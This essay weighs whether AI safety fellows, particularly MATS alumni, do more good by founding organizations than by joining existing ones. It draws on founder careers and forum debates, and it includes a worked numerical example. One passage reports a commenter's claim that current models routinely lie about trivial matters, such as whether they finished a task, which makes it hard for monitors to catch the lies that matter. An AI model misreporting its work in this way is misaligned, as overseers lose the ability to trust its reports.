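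Cadenza listed four researchers for the contest. Three of them were also doctoral students at universities in Germany and Britain, and one of those three was on leave at Google DeepMind, so the four probably amounted to much less than four full-time staff. None of the three team members named in the 2023 request was on the list. Laurito, who now leads the research, may have been the fourth founder. The newest of the four, Jord Nguyen, had held fellowships at Pivotal Research and Apart Research. Both can count Nguyen as a former fellow with a job in AI safety, and MATS counts Nguyen's employer as an organization founded by its alumni.

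A count of organizations most obviously leaves out their size. Apollo has about forty people and Cadenza a handful. MATS's 10% figure counts people, so it may even give Cadenza four times the weight of Simplex, because Shai was at PIBBSS rather than MATS. Still, a small group can be useful. Cadenza cost very little for most of its existence, and it worked on one question long enough to build something other researchers use.

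### Founders who moved on

Thomas Larsen attended MATS in summer 2022 and again that winter, continued his research at MIRI and then left to found the Center for AI Policy. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he is now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and where he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. MATS does not report what became of the Center. Larsen's time at MIRI also makes it harder to credit MATS with the Center's founding, because he moved from technical research to advocacy, and MIRI may have influenced that change as much as MATS did.

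PRISM Eval's chief executive, Nicolas Miailhe, was an unusually experienced co-founder. According to MATS's *Nico Miailhe*, he had co-founded The Future Society, an AI governance organization, and led it until December 2023. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, the MATS alumnus, had tested GPT-4 before its release while working as a contractor for the evaluation group METR. According to MATS's *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*, he presented PRISM Eval's automated attack system at the AI summit in Paris before turning to WeaveMind.

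Feuillade-Montixi's later projects have been less clearly about safety. In *AI powered knowledge management system for alignment research*, Feuillade-Montixi requested $14,000 to $20,000 for a tool to organize notes and conversations. AI researchers would help design it, and other office workers would be the wider market. According to the website Mythos, WeaveMind makes a programming language in which AI can write other AI systems. The language has built-in points where a person must make a decision, which could make those systems safer, but it is also a general product for building AI systems faster. If MATS counts WeaveMind as a safety start-up, that is a judgment another program might not make.

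Supporters of founding organizations can reply that a closure wastes less than it seems to, because the staff take their skills elsewhere. The careers of Larsen and Kay Kozaronek both fit this argument. Running an advocacy group presumably helped Larsen write about governments in *AI 2027*, which reached many readers. Kozaronek credits MATS with an "entrepreneurial spirit" and some practice in fundraising, and has gone from Cadenza to AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats together with AI safety experts.

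Both of them appear on MATS's website, however, and a founder who gave up and left the field is less likely to be listed there. People also learn in ordinary jobs, and Larsen might have learned as much about policy at an existing think tank, without having to raise money and hire staff. To test the reply, MATS could publish where every alumni founder was working three years after starting their organization, including those whose organizations had closed and so dropped out of its count of "active" start-ups.

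## Whether founding an organization does more good than joining one

Hobbhahn, Larsen and Kozaronek could have worked for someone else instead of founding organizations. If they would have done more good that way, a fellowship that encouraged them to found harmed the field, however many organizations it can list. The two best-known arguments for founding come from people who have a stake in the answer and admit their bias. Hobbhahn wrote one four months after launching Apollo, and Kidd, who wrote the other, runs a program that cites its alumni who founded organizations to donors.

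### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, published in September 2023, Hobbhahn wrote that it is normally smarter to join an organization, learn from its senior people and help it grow. He thought AI safety was an exception because it had far more capable people than places for them. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he estimated that its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations.

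Hobbhahn guessed that the whole field had 2 to 20 times as many talented people as places. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method for this and relied on his impressions of the people whom training programs and employers were turning away.

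Hobbhahn then asked how fast the field had to grow. It had perhaps 100 to 500 full-time workers, while the Manhattan Project had about 130,000 people and the Apollo program about 400,000. If making AI safe is as hard as those projects, the field needs to become roughly a thousand times larger, which would take tenfold growth every five years to achieve by 2040. Hobbhahn preferred tenfold growth every two years because he expected powerful AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted much of the growth to come first. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in about four years (78% a year), but that doing it in two years (216% a year) would probably take new ones.

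The field has grown much more slowly than either rate. Kidd later reported growth of 25% a year, a rate at which the field would take about ten years to grow tenfold. This supports Hobbhahn's complaint that existing organizations expand too slowly. But Kidd's figure covers the whole field, including Apollo, Timaeus and the other new organizations, so founding more organizations has not made growth fast enough so far.

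Finally, Hobbhahn argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed. Many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some would have worked on making AI more capable. After a closure, they could apply elsewhere with more experience. He recommended starting with a trial in which two to five people work together for six months, perhaps at a program like MATS, and disband if it goes badly. He wanted funders to offer a standard package of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people.

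This argument is more convincing for staff than for founders. Someone rejected by every employer gives up little by joining a start-up, but someone who can lead one probably has other offers.

### Managers and money

In the comments on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ben West guessed that most people capable of founding an organization could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that this depended on how different their research plans were from anyone else's and how large the field needed to be. He also doubted they would get to manage many people, since existing organizations were hiring so slowly.

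West questioned that last point. The standard assumption is that large and small companies grow at the same percentage rate, so large ones add more jobs. Apollo, one of the successes, went from eight people to about forty in roughly three years, far faster than the field, but an organization of 200 could have added the same 32 jobs by growing 5% a year.

Magdalena Wache once thought that enlarging existing organizations was better than founding new ones, because existing organizations already have managers and operations staff and offer more colleagues. After talking to a few people who worked at such organizations, Wache concluded that scaling is much harder than it looks. Large organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's reputation affects the others. Wache added that ordinary companies seem to face the same problems, since they tend to press their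 staff to work longer hours instead of hiring more people.

Wache's account explains why an organization might turn down good applicants even when it could pay them, but it gives less reason to think that founding new organizations is the remedy. Splitting a hundred researchers into ten groups avoids the troubles of a large organization, but then ten people have to raise money, hire and set direction, and people who can do all three may be the hardest to find. Some would-be founders, however, don't have the option of joining an organization. Another commenter, Shay Ben Moshe, pointed out that many people live in countries with no AI safety organizations and can't or don't want to move.

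Funders were also cautious about new organizations. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical safety research. She was open to proposals for new organizations but warned that people who followed Hobbhahn's advice would not necessarily find it easy to raise money from her. In her experience, seed grants often led to complications, particularly with young founders, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying people to start an organization than for paying the same people to study or change careers. Linch, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, expected the fund to prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations even if it raised twice as much money.

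Thomas Kwa reported that lack of money had stopped hiring at the Center for AI Safety, an established group, and nearly stopped it at another, FAR AI, though he later added that this did not prove money was the main limit on hiring. Whether the limit is money or management matters for Hobbhahn's argument. If it is money, a new organization mostly moves jobs around, because the grant that pays its five researchers could have paid five more at FAR AI, but if it is management, a capable founder creates new jobs. Hobbhahn heard in 2023 that researchers were finding money tight, while large funders told him they wanted to spend more.

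### The argument over Kidd's essay

Kidd returned to the subject in November 2025 with *AI safety undervalues founders*, which he co-wrote with ChatGPT. He declared an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. His main argument is that a researcher adds one person's work, while a founder can recruit, train and employ many people. He thinks the field discourages founding because research jobs bring more prestige, better pay and easier access to advisers, and because grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back young organizations.

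The comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* are mostly more critical than the essay. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wanted more people to found organizations but thought Kidd had the argument backwards. He wrote that anyone who simply wants a bigger field should join Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR AI, because they can absorb huge numbers of people, though he thinks this would often be bad for the world. Kidd replied that a great founder would not grow the field more by joining one of them than by starting a research organization or training program. That may be true, but it applies only to great founders, and nobody can be sure beforehand of being one.

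Habryka's own worry was about founders' judgment. A company that makes something useless loses its customers, whereas a safety nonprofit can survive as long as donors like it. Its leader therefore needs an independent understanding of the problem, and Habryka would look for evidence of that in the person's publications or in long mentoring by someone who has it. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly and that those who run research organizations should often be leading papers. But he thought advocacy groups, training programs and product companies needed other skills.

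Another commenter feared that people who set out to be founders would drift toward whatever large funders and AI companies already approve of, because their approval lets a nonprofit grow. The commenter had more faith in "reluctant founders", researchers who build a team because they have found more work than they can do alone.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organization. Founders constantly make hard judgments without a senior colleague to defer to, and often never learn that they were wrong. He thought most attempts to start organizations in his own specialty were doomed, and he struggled to name a successful safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

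Someone asked whether Apollo had had one. Another commenter suggested its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, who joined soon after the start, but a third objected that Akin had no visible background in AI safety. So Apollo, the best-known organization on the MATS list, may be an exception to Nanda's rule. In his reply to Nanda, Kidd pointed out that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first asked him to be a mentor. Kidd now considers him one of the field's most effective mentors. Kidd also accepts that many start-ups will fail, which he thinks is normal in a healthy field.

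L Rudolf L agreed with Kidd that the field undervalues building things but objected to his advice on how to start. He thought people should found organizations to work on problems that everyone else is neglecting, and that nobody needs a fifth company that evaluates AI models or a fourth interpretability lab. He doubted that founders would find neglected problems by joining incubators and circulating pitches, which lead them toward what people already think. Kidd answered that there were only three or four evaluation groups of decent size, which he considered too few when models might help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the manipulation of people.

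Kidd and L Rudolf L want different things from a new organization. A fifth evaluation company serves Kidd's aim of a larger field because it creates as many jobs as the first did, though West could ask why the fourth company should not just hire those people. Timaeus, with its unusual mathematical agenda, is closer to what L Rudolf L wants. Apollo falls in between, since ARC Evals was already testing models when Apollo launched.

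### Multipliers that work in the wrong direction

A founder who hires ten people also multiplies any mistake about what they should work on. Jeremy, a commenter, argued that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem because they switch to an easier one that turns out to be useless. He accused MATS of this, saying it had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that Jeremy was referring to two mentors and that MATS had followed the advice of an expert committee. Jeremy later called MATS the best-run organization he had come across, but still thought people overrate multipliers, especially when founders are involved.

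Someone who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, largely in the hope of multiplier effects, gave a more troubling example. The participant this recruiter most clearly influenced had little interest in AI safety beforehand, decided to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to build more capable AI at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

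Kidd answered by estimating that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. MATS's career data, which seem to use a broader definition, show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% work in safety, about 10% work in capabilities. Most people would consider either figure a good result, but the recruiter's point was that people can foresee very little. A fellowship lasts a few months, and its alumni may then work for decades. When founders later change direction, they also change what everyone they hire works on.

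### What the founder gives up

One commenter argued that a person hired by an existing organization contributes only what the next candidate would not have, whereas without its founder an organization and all its jobs might not exist. This is a good reason to think founders matter more than their own output suggests, but it leaves out what the founder and staff would have done in other jobs.

An invented example shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose a capable person could take a management job and, compared with the next-best candidate, add as much each year as three ordinary researchers, or 15 researcher-years over five years. Alternatively, the person could found an organization with a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, it employs ten researchers for five years, five of whom would otherwise not have worked on safety. If it fails, it closes after one year, having achieved nothing,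 and the founder takes the management job for the remaining four years.

A successful organization adds 25 researcher-years and a failed one leaves 12, so founding is worth an average of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 12 = 17.2 researcher-years, slightly more than the job. If only two of the ten researchers are additional, the average drops to 11.2 and the job is better. The table also shows the results for someone who would add only one researcher's worth of work in a job.

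| Value in a job, per year | Taking the job | Founding, 5 of 10 staff additional | Founding, 2 of 10 staff additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 researchers | 15 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 researcher | 5 | 12.4 | 6.4 |

For the manager, founding does as much good as the alternative when about four of the ten staff are additional. Hobbhahn's argument therefore depends heavily on his guess about unused talent, because when good applicants have nowhere else to go, most of a new organization's staff are additional. The person with the weaker outside option does more good by founding in both columns, but this may not justify encouraging newcomers to found organizations. If Nanda is right, newcomers are also the least likely to succeed, and the 40% is much too high for them. The example also ignores what else the grant could have paid for.

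### Start-ups that do harm

The example ignores the possibility that an organization does harm. Habryka expected harm from a campaign to make young people into founders. He thought it would typically produce companies that sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that AI companies use to train their models. He expected the founders to describe the tasks as relevant to safety, and the AI companies to use them to make their models more capable.

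Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, against about 150 organizations that promote safety. On those figures, the average harmful start-up would have to do 75 times as much harm as the average helpful organization does good for the two groups to cancel out. But some people in the field count OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and either company could outweigh many small nonprofits, whether its effect is good or bad.

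Habryka replied that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. Kidd had also praised a group of organizations that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, including Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and Transluce. Habryka was much more pessimistic about them and offered a second bet, in which a small panel of trusted outsiders would judge in five years how they had turned out. This would be a better test than counting organizations, because the panel would look at what they had done.

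The two sides disagree about whether the environments are harmful. One commenter thought building them did some good, though less than most technical safety work. The commenter argued that current models lie so often about trivial things, such as whether they finished a task, that a monitor has trouble picking out the lies that matter, and that training away the routine lies would help. Habryka accepted that some environments might be useful but expected most to serve as general training material.

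A commenter called Cleo argued more broadly that founders of safety organizations should be cautious. Investors like founders who take risks because they can lose only the money they invest, while their gains have no limit, but a safety organization can do unlimited harm as well as unlimited good. Kidd thought that few start-ups could make things much worse when so many people are already working to advance AI. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company or a "toxic advocacy org".

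### Whether existing organizations can now hire more people

Hobbhahn hoped that at least half of MATS fellows would find jobs immediately after the program, but in 2023 he thought the field was not even close to that. By August 2026, MATS reported that 75% of earlier alumni were working in AI safety. This isn't quite the same measure, because many of them had had years to find a job, but it suggests that the field now absorbs most of the people MATS trains. It is weak evidence about the larger number of people MATS turns away, whom Hobbhahn also counted in the surplus.

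Money also seems less scarce for some employers, especially Resolution. Some people in the field now say talent, rather than funding, is the main constraint, and want more effort to go into experienced people who can start and lead organizations. This shortage of senior people can coexist with Hobbhahn's surplus, because the high end of his range consisted of people who needed a mentor, and mentoring them takes senior people.

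For an experienced researcher, West's objection has probably become stronger since 2023. There are now well-funded organizations to join, and a researcher who leaves one to found another takes a mentor away from the people who stay. A newcomer gains most from new organizations that are willing to train beginners, but those organizations need senior staff whom Resolution and the AI companies also want. Founding and joining can also overlap, since the Timaeus founders who moved to Resolution were in effect founding an organization and joining a larger one at the same time.

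### When founding is the purpose of the program

Until recently, MATS did little to produce founders. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that about 10% of alumni had founded something and that "about the only thing I did" was give a short talk in each program and invite interested fellows to chat. He did not claim credit for all of them, since he expected that most had already been interested in founding. MATS uses the same figure less modestly in its appeals.

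MATS is deliberately trying to produce founders with its Founding & Field-Building track, which runs for the first time from September to December 2026. People who apply to such a track presumably already want to start something. If a cohort of 150 includes 20 of them and 12 found an organization, while the other 130 fellows do so at the old rate of 10%, the cohort has 25 founders, or about 17%. The share of founders has then risen by two-thirds even though the rate among ordinary fellows is the same, and many of the 12 might have founded organizations without MATS.

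Comparing participants in the founder track with applicants who just missed admission would be less informative here, because many of the rejected applicants will found organizations too, even if the track is excellent. The track's main benefit could be helping founders start sooner, choose better problems or avoid bad hires, and a count of foundings would not capture these improvements.

A program can also meet a target for new organizations by producing weak ones, since registering a company takes little effort. Hobbhahn's six-month trial was supposed to let weak teams disband. If the track persuades a team to drop a bad idea and its members take jobs at Apollo, it has served them and their donors well, but that outcome would count as a failure if the measure were the number of new organizations.

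The incubator Catalyze Impact has faced this problem from the beginning. Kidd says that it has received "tons of applications from researchers", so it can choose among people who already want to found an organization. The eleven organizations it presents are therefore evidence that it achieves its aim. A donor would still need to know how many participants it took to produce them, and how many of the eleven are hiring with outside funding two years later.

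L Rudolf L objects that incubators steer founders toward ideas that are already popular. Kidd replied that many founders and funders have long lists of things they want someone to build. Catalyze and MATS could publish such lists before each cohort starts, and donors could later check which of those things someone had built.
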